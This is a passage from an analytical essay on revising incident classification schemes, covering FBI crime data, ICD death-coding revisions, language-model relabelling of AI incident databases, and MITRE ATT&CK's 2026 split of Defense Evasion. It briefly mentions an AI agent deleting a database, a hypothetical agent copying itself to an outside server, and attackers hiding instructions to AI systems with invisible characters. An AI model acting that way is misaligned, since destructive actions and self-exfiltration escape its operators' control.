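The new categories are still partly to blame, because recording more detail costs more. The Congressional Research Service's *NIBRS Participation Rates and Federal Crime Data Quality* (2022) cites an initial cost estimate of $130,000 to $200,000 for Anderson, South Carolina, a town with about 100 police officers. Many agencies delayed even though they could lose money by doing so, since the number of violent crimes reported to the FBI helps determine the size of several federal grants. States that switched successfully had generally funded the work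 and often passed laws requiring it. Five years' notice had not been enough by itself, and notice alone may also be insufficient for AI incident reporting, where much of the data is also voluntary.

### Counting the wrong thing consistently

A stable series can hide the change that matters most, as the security team's panel of evasion alerts did. A taxonomy that left out AI agents could give Congress ten years of comparable figures on AI incidents, but those figures would be of little use for deciding what to do about agents.

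One answer is to keep a few broad outcome categories fixed, such as death, injury, financial loss and destroyed data, and let the categories for causes change. The Replit deletion would count as destroyed data however researchers explained the agent's behavior. They could later split "agent error" into five kinds without changing the count of destroyed databases. The AI Incident Database already does this in part, with separate taxonomies for harms and technical failures.

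Crime statistics offer a test of this idea because the FBI now does something similar, publishing national totals for a few traditional offences and using NIBRS for the details. The idea works best for murder. The FBI could report that the 2025 murder rate, 4.1 per 100,000 people, matched those of 1955 and 1956, the lowest since its estimates began in 1936, without having to classify weapons or motives the same way throughout. But the murder rate is an imperfect measure of violence, because better emergency care can turn what would have been a murder into an assault.

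Outcomes also need redefining when people change their minds about what counts as harm, as happened with rape. In 2013 the FBI began collecting data under a revised definition that no longer required force, and the estimated rate rose 36% in a single year, from 26.9 to 36.5 per 100,000. The rates of murder, robbery and aggravated assault all fell that year, so the new definition probably accounts for most of the jump. Keeping the old definition would have preserved the trend but kept leaving out crimes that the FBI had come to regard as rape. Statisticians can measure such a break by classifying the same cases both ways, as they do with comparability ratios for causes of death.

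The FBI describes the 2025 rate of 36.1 as the lowest since 2012. The 2012 rate was 26.9 under the old definition, so this description could mislead readers into thinking that the rate had nearly returned to its 2012 level.

To count deaths involving AI, someone has to decide whether AI contributed to each death. If a person dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, one editor may include the case and another may not, depending on their views about causation. The cases counted in an outcome category can therefore change even when the category stays the same.

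Near misses are harder to handle. A taxonomy of completed harms would leave out most of the agent registry's records of actions by generative AI agents, since those actions did no harm. The taxonomy's maintainers could add a category for events that might have led to a death, but they would have to make assumptions about what an AI system can do and how people would stop it to decide which events belong there. If an agent copied itself to an outside server and engineers deleted the copy within an hour, the event might count as a minor breach of company rules in a taxonomy designed for chatbots, while someone worried about losing control of AI systems might consider it the most serious event of the year.

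Fixed outcome categories work best for harms that have already happened and most people would recognise. They are less useful for early warnings, because their classification depends on the threat model and will need revising as AI systems gain new abilities.

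## The view that versioning and relabelling can serve both needs

The FBI could continue its old crime series after 2021 because its new records contained all the details the old format needed. On this view, an incident database could do the same through any change of categories if its maintainers keep the original reports, mark every label with its taxonomy version, and relabel old records when the taxonomy changes. Analysts could then count ten years of incidents under either the old categories or the new ones, so maintainers wouldn't have to choose between revision and stability.

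In the invented example of the evasion panel, each alert would carry a label such as "E1, version 1" or "E1, version 2", so a filter could separate the two meanings. Relabelling the older alerts with the new categories would also let the panel show when attackers began to hide less and disable defences more, even if that happened before the split.

Drug companies already do some of this when they record side effects using MedDRA, a standard medical terminology released in numbered versions. Oracle's *Recode a MedDRA or MedDRA J dictionary* describes software that finds every case coded under one version and recodes it under another. A view-only mode lists the cases and fields that the update would change. Similar software from Veeva changes the coded terms but keeps the reporter's original words, so the next recoding can start from them.

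### Crosswalks

Relabelling an archive takes the least work with a crosswalk, because a program can apply it without anyone reading the records. The US government published large crosswalks for the move from the ninth to the tenth revision of the ICD. For hospital procedures alone, they had to link about 4,000 old codes to about 72,000 new ones, according to *Procedure Code Set General Equivalence Mappings*, a guide from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

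The tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases merged three codes for essential hypertension into one, so a program can convert the old codes without error. But it also split the single code for a heart attack into six, depending on which part of the heart was affected, and the old code doesn't include the information needed to choose among them.

The procedure guide gives the example of an old code for "repair of aneurysm". Surgeons can repair an aneurysm by cutting it out, replacing the vessel or narrowing it, and the new codes distinguish these methods. Only the patient's record shows which method the surgeon used.

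Sometimes the new scheme divides cases along different lines. Under the old codes, an open wound counted as "complicated" if it involved delayed healing, delayed treatment, infection or a foreign body. CMS explains that the new codes sort wounds by type, such as lacerations and punctures, and then by whether a foreign body is present. A few codes have no counterpart. CMS's *General Equivalence Mappings* marks these "No Map", including the old procedure code for an autopsy. The agency recommends the mappings for converting large databases, but advises staff who code an individual claim to work from the medical record.

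An analyst who has only the old labels could divide the old totals between the new labels in a fixed proportion. In the invented example, 70% of old evasion alerts would count as hiding and 30% as disabling defences. This gives the right totals for an average month, but it assumes the proportion never changed. If attackers had moved from 70:30 to 40:60 before the split, the converted series would not show the change that made the split worthwhile. MITRE's crosswalk for its April 2026 split of Defense Evasion has the same limitation wherever one old label has two possible successors.

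### Coding the same deaths twice

In bridge coding, statisticians classify the same cases under both versions of a taxonomy. The United States began using the tenth revision of the ICD for deaths in 1999. To prepare for the break in the statistics, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues took 1996 death certificates already coded under ICD-9 and coded them again under ICD-10 (*Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, 2001). Their preliminary results covered 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of the 1996 total.

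For each cause of death they calculated a comparability ratio:

deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

A ratio of 1 means the revision left the total unchanged. The table gives some final ratios from CDC's *Comparability ratio*, with the main reasons Anderson and colleagues found for them.

| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6974 | ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions, and coders record the other condition as the underlying cause |
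| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5812 | ICD-10 counts any mention of Alzheimer's, while ICD-9 put terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" elsewhere |
| Nephritis and related kidney disease | 1.2555 | ICD-10 moved end-stage kidney disease into this group |
| Homicide | 1.0020 | Coders classified nearly all cases the same way |

Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the preliminary comparability ratio of 0.6982 gives 64,144, the number that ICD-10 would probably have produced that year. Compared with that figure, deaths fell by only 0.7%. The ICD-10 rules also changed the ranking of causes. When Anderson and colleagues recoded the 1996 deaths under ICD-10, Alzheimer's disease entered the top ten in eighth place and chronic liver disease dropped out.

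A comparability ratio corrects totals but cannot relabel individual deaths. It also measures only the net change, so the ratio could be 1 even if many deaths had moved into and out of a category. The CDC warns that the national ratios may not suit particular ages, races or sexes, because causes of death differ between these groups.

Ratios can also go out of date quickly. Most of the deaths that ICD-10 added to Alzheimer's disease came from the ICD-9 category presenile dementia. Deaths in that category rose from 11,877 in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998, much faster than deaths coded to Alzheimer's itself under ICD-9. Anderson and colleagues therefore estimated that their ratio of 1.55 for 1996 would have been at least 1.69 for 1998, and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. The mix of AI incidents probably changes faster than the mix of dementia diagnoses, so a ratio for AI incidents might be useful for only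 a year or two.

Bridge coding has been rare, probably in part because it takes so much work. Software rejected about 20% of the 1996 records, which left more than 450,000 to code by hand. According to *Cause-of-death data series to monitor cause-specific mortality across time and space*, only the United States, the United Kingdom and France have done such studies, and the 1996 data are the only American ones still accessible.

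AI incident databases are small enough that their maintainers could recode every record. But in small categories, the ratio of new to old counts is unstable. If a category has 10 incidents under the old definition and 15 under the new one, the ratio is 1.5, but deciding two borderline cases differently could make it 1.3 or 1.7.

### Relabelling with language models

Applying a split properly means going back to the reports, which is much less work with language models. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented a tool that reads the raw reports in the AI Incident Database and labels each incident under several taxonomies. The results appear on the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covered 1,600 incidents in November 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*.

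Mylius argued for automating the classification of incident reports because people may soon be unable to keep up with their number, and because a model can apply new or updated taxonomies to data already classified under a different system. Researchers could then combine datasets that used incompatible categories and look for trends across them.

The 2025 version of the tool sent two requests per incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. For the first, the model summarised the reports, identified the harms they described and classified the type of risk and its cause. For the second, it rated the severity of each harm using only a structured account of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The tool also saved a short justification for every label, which lets a person investigate a doubtful one.

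Mylius checked some of the results himself and estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating 1 or 2 points away from the one a human would have given. Some ratings were much further off, sometimes because the reports were sparse or inconsistent. He advised readers to treat the trends as illustrative until a fuller study had checked them.

### How accurate are the labels?

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal test, a pilot study of ten incidents. The researchers chose one incident from each of the tracker's seven risk domains and an extra one from each of the three most common domains. Eight models, including Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time, labelled the incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research did the same, using the same reports and instructions. The reviewers worked separately, then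 discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels, which the researchers compared with the models' labels.

For scales with a natural order, they measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size, so a two-level disagreement carries four times the penalty of a one-level disagreement.

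The two humans agreed only modestly with each other, scoring 0.31 on severity (conventionally "fair") and 0.56 on the EU AI Act's risk levels ("moderate"). Several models matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on severity, risk domain and cause. On the more detailed subdomains, the models that fell short did so by about one incident.

The models did much worse on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight scored below zero. The researchers asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' explanations and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded human agreement on all five taxonomies.

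This result is encouraging for such a cheap method, but ten incidents is a very small sample. A model that labelled nine of ten correctly could have a true accuracy as low as about 55%. The researchers also tested the clarified instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them, so accuracy on new incidents would probably be lower. They plan to set aside human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

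The comparison probably favors the models in another way. The human score measures how well the two reviewers agreed with each other, while each model's score measures how well it agreed with labels that both reviewers had discussed and corrected. If reviewers sometimes make careless mistakes, a model that makes just as many would still agree with the corrected labels more often than the reviewers agreed with each other.

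*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, avoided this problem by comparing a model with each of two annotators separately. On 300 records, the model agreed with each annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other. This is stronger evidence that models can follow a labelling scheme, but deciding whether a report mentions an investigation or a lawsuit may be easier than judging how severe a harm is.

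In November 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's overview page for the tracker still listed its systematic validation study as unfinished. On another page, the Initiative described the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two experts, and promised an article on the subject. It also reported there that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation had risen every year from 2021 to 2025. *Time* magazine and the 2026 *World Disasters Report* have both used the tracker's results, so people were relying on the labels before anyone had checked them on a large sample.

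### Facts that nobody recorded

Relabelling can use only what the original report contains. The designers of a new category often care about a detail because earlier reporters ignored it.

Rereading a record cannot supply a detail it never contained, as the ICD-10 study found with road deaths. Under ICD-9, coders could assume that an accident on a road involved a motor vehicle. ICD-10 required an explicit mention on the death certificate, which many certificates lacked, and recorded deaths from motor vehicle accidents fell by 15%. American officials then restored the old assumption for accidents on roads, and the fall shrank to about 2.5%. Similarly, ICD-9 counted a fracture with no stated cause as a fall and ICD-10 did not, which accounts for most of a 16% drop in recorded deaths from falls.

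An old news article about a faulty AI system may not say whether the system acted alone or a person approved each step. If a new taxonomy requires an answer, a language model relabelling the article may supply a plausible one, and the MIT researchers note that models occasionally invent details. Maintainers can reduce this risk by including "unknown" as an option. Mylius's tool also estimates whether each incident's reports contain enough information for a reliable label. But if half of the old records are labelled "unknown", the new series is effectively useful only from the time reporters began to record the missing fact.

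Original reports can also disappear. In the final ICD-10 file, 21,290 of 2,318,212 deaths have no new codes. Miniño and Anderson explain in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File* that some input files were lost and others lacked later corrections to the cause of death. These gaps affected only 0.9% of records, in a system where doctors complete a standard form for every death. AI incident databases have no such form and depend heavily on journalists.

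Even a constant definition cannot correct for changes in what people report. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches for incidents matching a precisely worded question instead of using a taxonomy. In effect, it lets researchers define a new category whenever they need one.

They asked how many conversations with US users seeking support involved a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The tool found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but its estimate of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. The question was the same for both years, but several 2025 entries described large groups of cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its user population.

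### When the classifier changes

Mylius's 2025 article says the tool used "the latest version" of Claude Sonnet. The labels from such a pipeline can change whenever the developer releases a new model, even if the taxonomy stays the same.

Suppose an old model finds 80% of the fraud cases in a database and its replacement finds 92%. If each model labels only the incidents that arrive while it is in use, recorded fraud cases will rise by 15% (0.92 ÷ 0.80 = 1.15) with no increase in fraud. The taxonomy's version number would not show that the model had changed, so each label also needs to include the model's name and the version of its instructions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, for instance, names OpenAI's o3-mini as the model that generates details such as harm type and severity.

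A model can also label the same incident differently from one run to the next. When the MIT researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave consistent labels 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, only 69%. Even at 94%, labelling 1,600 incidents a second time could change roughly a hundred labels in each taxonomy. These random changes mostly cancel out in large categories, but they could noticeably alter a category with only a dozen incidents.

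Bridge coding can also correct for changes of model. *COVID-19 as cause of death*, a Dutch study, notes that researchers have used it to compare manual with automated coding. A database's maintainers could run the old and new models on the same incidents and publish the ratio for each category. They would need to do this before the developer withdraws the old model, or use a model whose weights they can download and keep.

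The MIT group plans to reclassify the full database with an updated model and revised instructions. This will prevent a break partway through the series, because one pipeline will have produced all the labels. It may also change trends that others have already cited. Publishing the old labels next to the new ones would let them see how much of the difference came from the new pipeline.

Changing the model that classifies incidents may matter less for ranking risks than for comparing counts over time. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used language models to sort 6,639 incidents into the categories of a well-known list of security risks. They compared their baseline classifier with four other models on incidents that a person had checked. The baseline put too many incidents into a few crowded categories, but its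 ranking of the categories was close to the true one (a correlation of 0.918), and none of the other models produced a reliably better ranking. Someone who wants to know which risks are most common could therefore change models fairly safely, but someone comparing this year's count with last year's would at least need to correct for each model's errors.

Statistical adjustment cannot correct every classification error. It can scale up a category that a classifier uses too rarely, but not one that it never uses. About 38% of the human-checked incidents belonged under "out of scope", but the baseline classifier never used that label and put them all in other categories. One of the other models labelled about half of these incidents correctly.

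### Why rare categories fill with mistakes

New categories usually start out rare, and even a fairly accurate classifier performs badly on rare categories. Suppose 2% of the records in an archive belong to a new category. The classifier finds 90% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest (its false-positive rate).

Out of 1,000 records, 20 belong to the category, and the classifier finds 18 of them. It also wrongly flags 49 of the other 980, or 5%. Altogether it flags 67 records, or 6.7% of the archive, which makes the category appear more than three times as common as it is. Only 18 of the 67 flagged records, about 27%, are correct.

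The next table repeats the calculation for other true shares, with the same classifier.

| True share of records | Share flagged | Flagged records that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 8% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 4% | 8.4% | 43% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 89% |

The false positives also hide growth. If the true share doubles from 2% to 4%, the flagged share rises by only about a quarter, from 6.7% to 8.4%. Anyone who added the category to notice a new danger early would see a slow increase instead of a rapid one.

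An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share, then dividing by the difference between the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. In this example, (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) gives the true 2%. But the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the analyst uses 4% instead of 5%, the estimate becomes 3.1%, and with 6% it becomes 0.8%.

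Having people check the flagged records works better. In an archive of 1,600 incidents, they would need to read only about 107 to find 29 real cases, and would miss roughly three that the model had not flagged. This produces a list of actual incidents that investigators can study. For a small database, relabelling by model and then by hand seems to be a good way to introduce a rare category.

Real classifiers make errors on this scale. Lambros and Wilson found that 93% of the incidents their models labelled as prompt injection (hiding malicious instructions in the text that a model reads) were labelled correctly. The figure was 13% for a narrow category, attacks on the databases that AI systems use to look up information. The models often confused these attacks with cases in which someone had corrupted a system's training data, so unclear category boundaries caused at least some of the errors.

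Another group at OWASP, the organisation behind the list, had collected and labelled 46 incidents involving AI agents. Lambros and Wilson's models also classified these incidents, but reproduced only 26% of the labels. The sample is small, and some of the disagreement may come from the human labels, but the result suggests that a maintainer who uses a model to relabel agent incidents should check its output.

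Categories can also overlap so much that no single label is right. A deepfake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, as deliberate abuse of AI, or as the use of images to get around a safety filter. Lambros and Wilson's models had to assign one label, which increased that category's total at the expense of the others. The MIT researchers suggest scoring each category's relevance to an incident, which would preserve more information but make simple yearly counts harder to produce.

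### Keeping the labels as they stood

An auditor checking whether a company reported its serious incidents in 2024 needs to know how the company classified them that year. If someone has since replaced those labels, the company may appear to have ignored incidents that nobody considered serious at the time. Replacing the labels could also erase the evidence of a genuine failure to report.

Maintainers can avoid this by adding new labels without deleting the old ones. The ICD-10 file, for example, lists each death's new codes in extra columns beside the original ones. An incident database would also need to store the date of each label, the taxonomy and model versions behind it, and any later corrections. It could then reproduce both the totals that a past audit relied on and the totals under current definitions. Storage is cheap, so the main difficulty is making clear which version each figure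 comes from. After the FBI revised its 2021 estimates, politicians could argue over two official versions of the same trend, and every relabelled year could lead to a similar dispute.

Relabelling also leaves much of the work of a revision undone, because it changes only the records. Engineers still have to edit detection rules, staff still have to learn the new categories, and legislators still have to amend any law that contains the old ones. In the cost model above, the best interval between revisions was ten years when each revision cost 400. If relabelling the archive accounted for half of that cost and a language model reduced that half to almost nothing, the best interval would fall to about seven years. Maintainers could reasonably revise more often, but their users would still have reason to ask them to wait.

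## Did users delay the revision of MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques?

ATT&CK is a good test of whether users' dependence on a taxonomy delays its revision, because many organisations build on it and one maintainer can change it on a set date. MITRE cites a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organisations called the catalogue "critical" or "very important" to their security strategy. MITRE split the catalogue's Defense Evasion tactic in April 2026, years after people first remarked on its size. Concern for users clearly affected how MITRE made the change and probably added some months, but the evidence that users caused the longer delay is much weaker.

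### How the catalogue works

MITRE first made ATT&CK for its own experiments, in which researchers staged mock attacks on a monitored part of the company's network and tested how well a defending team could detect them. Both teams needed a common list of what real attackers do, so in September 2013 MITRE drew one up for Windows networks. The first public version, released in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, *MITRE ATT&CK®*).

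The catalogue now also has sub-techniques, which describe more specific methods than techniques do. For example, an attacker who wants passwords (the tactic Credential Access) might use the technique Brute Force. One of its sub-techniques is Password Spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. A technique can serve several goals, so MITRE sometimes lists it under more than one tactic.

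In July 2016 MITRE let users refer to techniques on its site by identifier instead of by name. In the same update, it renamed the tactic Host Enumeration to Discovery. This kind of change breaks a filter that uses names but not one that uses identifiers.

The catalogue as a whole has a two-part version number. MITRE's *Version History* explains that a main release raises the first part, while corrections of typos and data raise the second. MITRE has published two main releases a year since 2020 and keeps most old versions online, so users can still look up old definitions.

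### Two earlier overhauls

By early 2020 the Enterprise part of the catalogue, which covers organisations' computer networks, had 266 techniques that varied widely in breadth. PowerShell had its own entry, for instance, as did the much broader Scripting. MITRE cut the list to 156 techniques and moved the narrower behaviours into 272 sub-techniques.

Many old techniques became sub-techniques. Others had no single successor. Scripting, for example, was deprecated and split by programming language. MITRE also dropped a few entries, including Hypervisor, because attackers didn't seem to use them.

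MITRE published the new structure in March 2020 as a beta on a separate site. It planned to keep the old catalogue official for about three months while users sent feedback and prepared to switch. The final version came out in July with 12 more sub-techniques than the beta.

The techniques MITRE created in that release included Hide Artifacts and Impair Defenses. Impair Defenses grouped ways of stopping a defence from working. MITRE had therefore already separated some forms of hiding from some forms of disabling, as techniques within the same tactic.

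In the next overhaul, version 18 of October 2025, MITRE replaced the detection notes in each technique with 691 "detection strategies" and 1,739 more specific "analytics", and deprecated the list of data sources that security products had used. It had explained the reasons in a blog post three months earlier.

| Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 96 | – | 96 |
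| July 2016 | 121 | – | 121 |
| Early 2020 | 266 | – | 266 |
| July 2020 (version 7) | 156 | 272 | 428 |
| October 2025 (version 18) | 216 | 475 | 691 |
| April 2026 (version 19) | 222 | 475 | 697 |
| October 2026 (version 20) | 227 | 479 | 706 |

Between July 2020 and October 2025 the total grew by 263 entries, or 61%. Defense Evasion remained a single tactic throughout.

### The trouble with Defense Evasion

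Smith (2018) wrote in Tripwire's *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework*, a blog series with one post per tactic, that Defense Evasion, the fifth of twelve, had more techniques than any tactic covered so far. Smith also observed that some evasion techniques trick antivirus software into not inspecting a file, while others, such as disabling security tools, are noisy and easier to detect. MITRE later adopted a similar distinction, but Smith didn't propose splitting the tactic and thought defenders could cope with the whole list.

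By April 2025 the tactic had 47 techniques, according to *TA0005 Defense Evasion*, Y-Security's copy of MITRE's entry. That is more than a fifth of the 216 techniques in the Enterprise catalogue later that year. The number was high partly because the definition covered everything attackers do to avoid detection, from uninstalling security software to encrypting scripts. It also included techniques from other tactics if they had "the added benefit of subverting defenses". Much of what a careful attacker does has that benefit, so the tactic was almost certain to become a catch-all.

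At a conference in October 2025, Cat Self of MITRE presented the plan to replace the Defense Evasion tactic. MITRE lists the talk as "New Tactics in Enterprise". According to *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*, notes on the talk published by the security software company D3, Self said the tactic was too big and had become a "dumping ground". Self's main objection was that a tactic should be an attacker's goal, such as getting into a network or keeping access to it, whereas attackers evade defences throughout an attack, whatever their goal at the time.

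This objection doesn't clearly favour the new categories. It would also count against Stealth, one of the two replacements, because attackers try to stay hidden throughout an attack. Avoiding detection also seems to fit Strom and colleagues' definition of a tactic as a short-term goal during an attack.

A better reason for the split is that hiding and disabling call for different responses. If an attacker is hiding, the security tools still work, and analysts need to search the tools' records for malicious activity that looks normal. If an attacker has disabled a tool, its records may have stopped or become unreliable, so the team needs to contain the attack at once and check the tool. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) draws this contrast. An analyst who sees only the label "Defense Evasion" can't tell which response is needed.

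### What changed in April 2026

MITRE explained its reasons for the split in a March 2026 blog post, then released version 19 on April 28 with a second post on how to switch. The table shows the main changes to identifiers and what happens to a filter that nobody edits.

| Before | After | Effect on an old filter |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (TA0005) | Stealth (TA0005) and Defense Impairment (TA0112) | A filter on TA0005 still runs, but the code has a narrower meaning |
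| Impair Defenses (T1562) and two sub-techniques (T1562.001 and T1562.006) | Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) | A filter on the old codes misses alerts from updated rules |
| Firewall sub-technique (T1562.004) | Disable or Modify System Firewall (T1686) | A filter on the old code misses alerts from updated rules |
| Exploitation for Defense Evasion (T1211) | Exploitation for Stealth (T1211) and Exploitation for Defense Impairment (T1687) | A filter on T1211 still runs, but the code has a narrower meaning |

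MITRE revoked the remaining sub-techniques of T1562 and reissued them under new codes. Most other techniques kept their codes and only moved to a different tactic. A few moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation. MITRE placed some under both new tactics because the same action can serve either purpose.

The plan had changed since Self's talk. In October the second tactic was still called Impair Defenses. MITRE had also proposed deleting the technique Modify Registry, after reviewing 269 recorded uses and finding that attackers almost always changed the Windows registry as a step towards something else. But MITRE still lists it, under Defense Impairment. That tactic also includes Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure, most of which the October plan would have put under Stealth, but not Debugger Evasion, which the plan had assigned to the second tactic. MITRE and its users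 evidently hadn't settled how to divide the techniques between the two tactics when they began to discuss the split in public.

MITRE reclassified its own examples of past attacks. *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), an entry MITRE created on April 14, covers the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid and the software and groups that have switched off security tools since. The entry keeps some of the old wording, such as its description of Akira, a ransomware group, as disabling tools "for defense evasion".

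### One identifier with two meanings

MITRE retired T1562 and issued new codes, but it reused TA0005 for Stealth. An existing filter on TA0005 therefore produces no error.

The old definition's first example of evasion was uninstalling or disabling security software. Under the same code, MITRE's *Stealth* covers only concealment "without modifying security controls", which excludes that example. As with the reused code in the invented evasion panel, a manager could mistake a lower count caused by the narrower definition for a fall in attacks.

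Users can partly separate the old and new meanings in alerts stored in Elastic's software, because each alert includes the tactic's name as well as its code. MITRE changed the name, so a filter on "Defense Evasion" finds only alerts labelled under the old definition, and a filter on "Stealth" finds only those labelled under the new one. Codes are usually more stable than names across revisions, but here users who filtered by name were less likely to mix up the two meanings. Neither field contains the ATT&CK version, which would have shown explicitly which definition applied.

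Elastic suggests a filter that accepts either TA0005 or TA0112 to show alerts from before and after the change together. The result only approximates the old series, because alerts for techniques that moved to other tactics drop out as engineers update their rules, and rules for new techniques such as Social Engineering can add alerts that the old series didn't include.

MITRE doesn't explain in its release notes why it reused TA0005. If it did so to spare users from editing their filters and rules, it chose format compatibility over meaning compatibility.

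### How long was the delay?

The revision lag depends on when Defense Evasion became inadequate, and there are several possible dates.

| Possible starting point | Time until the split |
|---|---|
| August 2018: Smith remarks on the number of techniques | 7 years 8 months |
| July 2020: MITRE creates Impair Defenses as a separate technique | 5 years 9 months |
| October 2025: Self publicly calls the tactic a "dumping ground" | 6 months |

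Smith's remark shows that the tactic was large in 2018, but a large category can still be useful. The 2020 date is more persuasive because MITRE had by then worked out part of the later distinction, although a complete split still required it to decide where dozens of other techniques belonged. The October 2025 date is certainly too late, because MITRE must have recognised the problem before preparing a solution.

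Users' influence is clearest in the last six months. According to D3, MITRE had finished remapping its examples by the time of the talk and was asking users how to introduce the change with the least disruption. It published a map of the proposed changes for them to discuss. Version 18 came out two weeks later, on October 28, without the split. MITRE seems to have held back a largely prepared revision for one release so that users could comment and get ready, much as it did with the three-month beta in 2020. At least some of this time may have improved the result, given how much the plan changed.

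Self began the talk by apologising for the disruption and stressed that MITRE did not take "breaking things" lightly. The team knew that companies had built automated tools around its identifiers. Because the split would be disruptive anyway, MITRE planned a wider clean-up at the same time, which Self compared to ripping off a Band-Aid. In the cost model above, combining changes makes sense if each revision requires a fixed amount of work from users, such as reviewing all their rules. Users then do that work less often, but a small correction may have to wait for a large one.

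### Did users cause the longer delay?

There is less evidence about the years before October 2025. MITRE replaced a list of 266 techniques in 2020, which it probably would not have done if it had been unwilling to disrupt its users. It also released version 18 six months before the split, although Adam Pennington, who leads ATT&CK, had warned that the version's changes were "most likely to break your products".

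A comparison within ATT&CK also counts against users' dependence on the catalogue as the main cause of delay. MITRE publishes a separate catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems, such as those that run power plants. It presumably has far fewer users than the Enterprise catalogue, so if dependence slowed revision, MITRE should have been able to restructure it sooner. But MITRE added sub-techniques to Enterprise in July 2020 and to the industrial catalogue only in April 2026. One likely reason is that the industrial catalogue had only 83 techniques before the change, so it needed sub-techniques less. MITRE may also have given its limited time to the catalogue that more people used, in which case heavy use led MITRE to revise Enterprise sooner.

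Disagreement about how to replace the old tactic could explain much of the delay. Some techniques both hide an attacker and weaken a defence, and during the final six months MITRE moved several between the new categories or restored them to the catalogue. Finding a division that was clearly better than the old tactic may have taken years.

A shortage of staff could also explain the timing. The review of Modify Registry alone covered 269 examples, and the Enterprise catalogue in version 18 described 172 groups of attackers and 784 pieces of software. MITRE had to keep these entries up to date and publish two releases a year while it prepared the split. But MITRE didn't mention staffing as a reason for the timing in its release notes.

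Finally, the old tactic may have done too little harm for replacing it to seem urgent. Most of the detail in ATT&CK is in the techniques, which MITRE kept revising. If attackers' methods change as slowly as Donohue argues, the harm from waiting would also have grown slowly.

New threats entered the catalogue much faster than the tactic changed. Researchers first reported in March 2024 that attackers were persuading people to paste malicious commands into their own computers, and MITRE added a sub-technique for this about a year later. AI-related additions took about as long or less. In September 2025 Anthropic disrupted a spying campaign that used Claude Code, and MITRE had added an entry for it by April 2026. Version 19 also added techniques for using public AI services to research a target and for generating content. It included an entry for LAMEHUG, the first malware known to query a language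 model during a live operation.

Version 20 of MITRE's ATT&CK, released in October 2026, added more techniques in which attackers use or target AI, and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Keeping Defense Evasion for so long therefore didn't stop MITRE from adding AI to ATT&CK.

MITRE took months to add an entry but years to draw a new boundary. This could be because users' dependence on the catalogue discouraged restructuring, or simply because restructuring is harder. Adding an entry requires evidence that attackers do something new, while splitting a tactic requires a decision about every technique already in it.

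Some of the AI-related additions also follow the catalogue's older practice of classifying what attackers do, whatever tools they use. The technique Generate Content covers text, audio and video that attackers make by hand, buy or produce with AI, so monthly counts of its use would not show whether attackers were relying more on AI. The entry for the Anthropic campaign records the AI agent's role, but its technique labels do not.

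On this evidence, consulting users accounts for perhaps six months of MITRE's delay before the split and about three months of its delay in 2020. Users may also have contributed to the earlier years of delay, but neither MITRE's release notes nor the account of Self's talk is as explicit about this as the 1938 preface to the disease classification.

### What users still had to do

MITRE published a crosswalk for the split, which D3 recommends as the quickest way to find out which rules need attention. Many detection rules have a technique label as well as a tactic label, so a program can often choose the new tactic by looking up the technique in the crosswalk. A rule labelled Masquerading, for example, belongs under Stealth. A person needs to decide only when the technique belongs to both tactics or the rule has no technique label.

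A company with 60 rules of its own under Defense Evasion would need ten hours to review them all at ten minutes each. If 50 of them cover techniques that map to only one new tactic, a program can update those, and a person can review the other ten in an hour and 40 minutes. If the company's archive stores the technique behind each alert, the same lookup from technique to tactic could divide most old alerts between hiding and disabling, so the company could extend the new series to earlier dates.

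ATT&CK Sync, a website from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, compares the text of techniques in different versions of the catalogue. Its comparison of versions 18 and 19 includes a passage on attackers who use invisible characters to hide instructions to AI systems in emails and documents. The site spares users from reading hundreds of entries to find what changed, but they still have to decide what the changes mean for their own rules and update those rules.

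Software companies can also do part of that work. Elastic automatically updated the labels on its ready-made rules. For rules that customers wrote themselves, it shows how many are affected and marks each outdated code with a warning.

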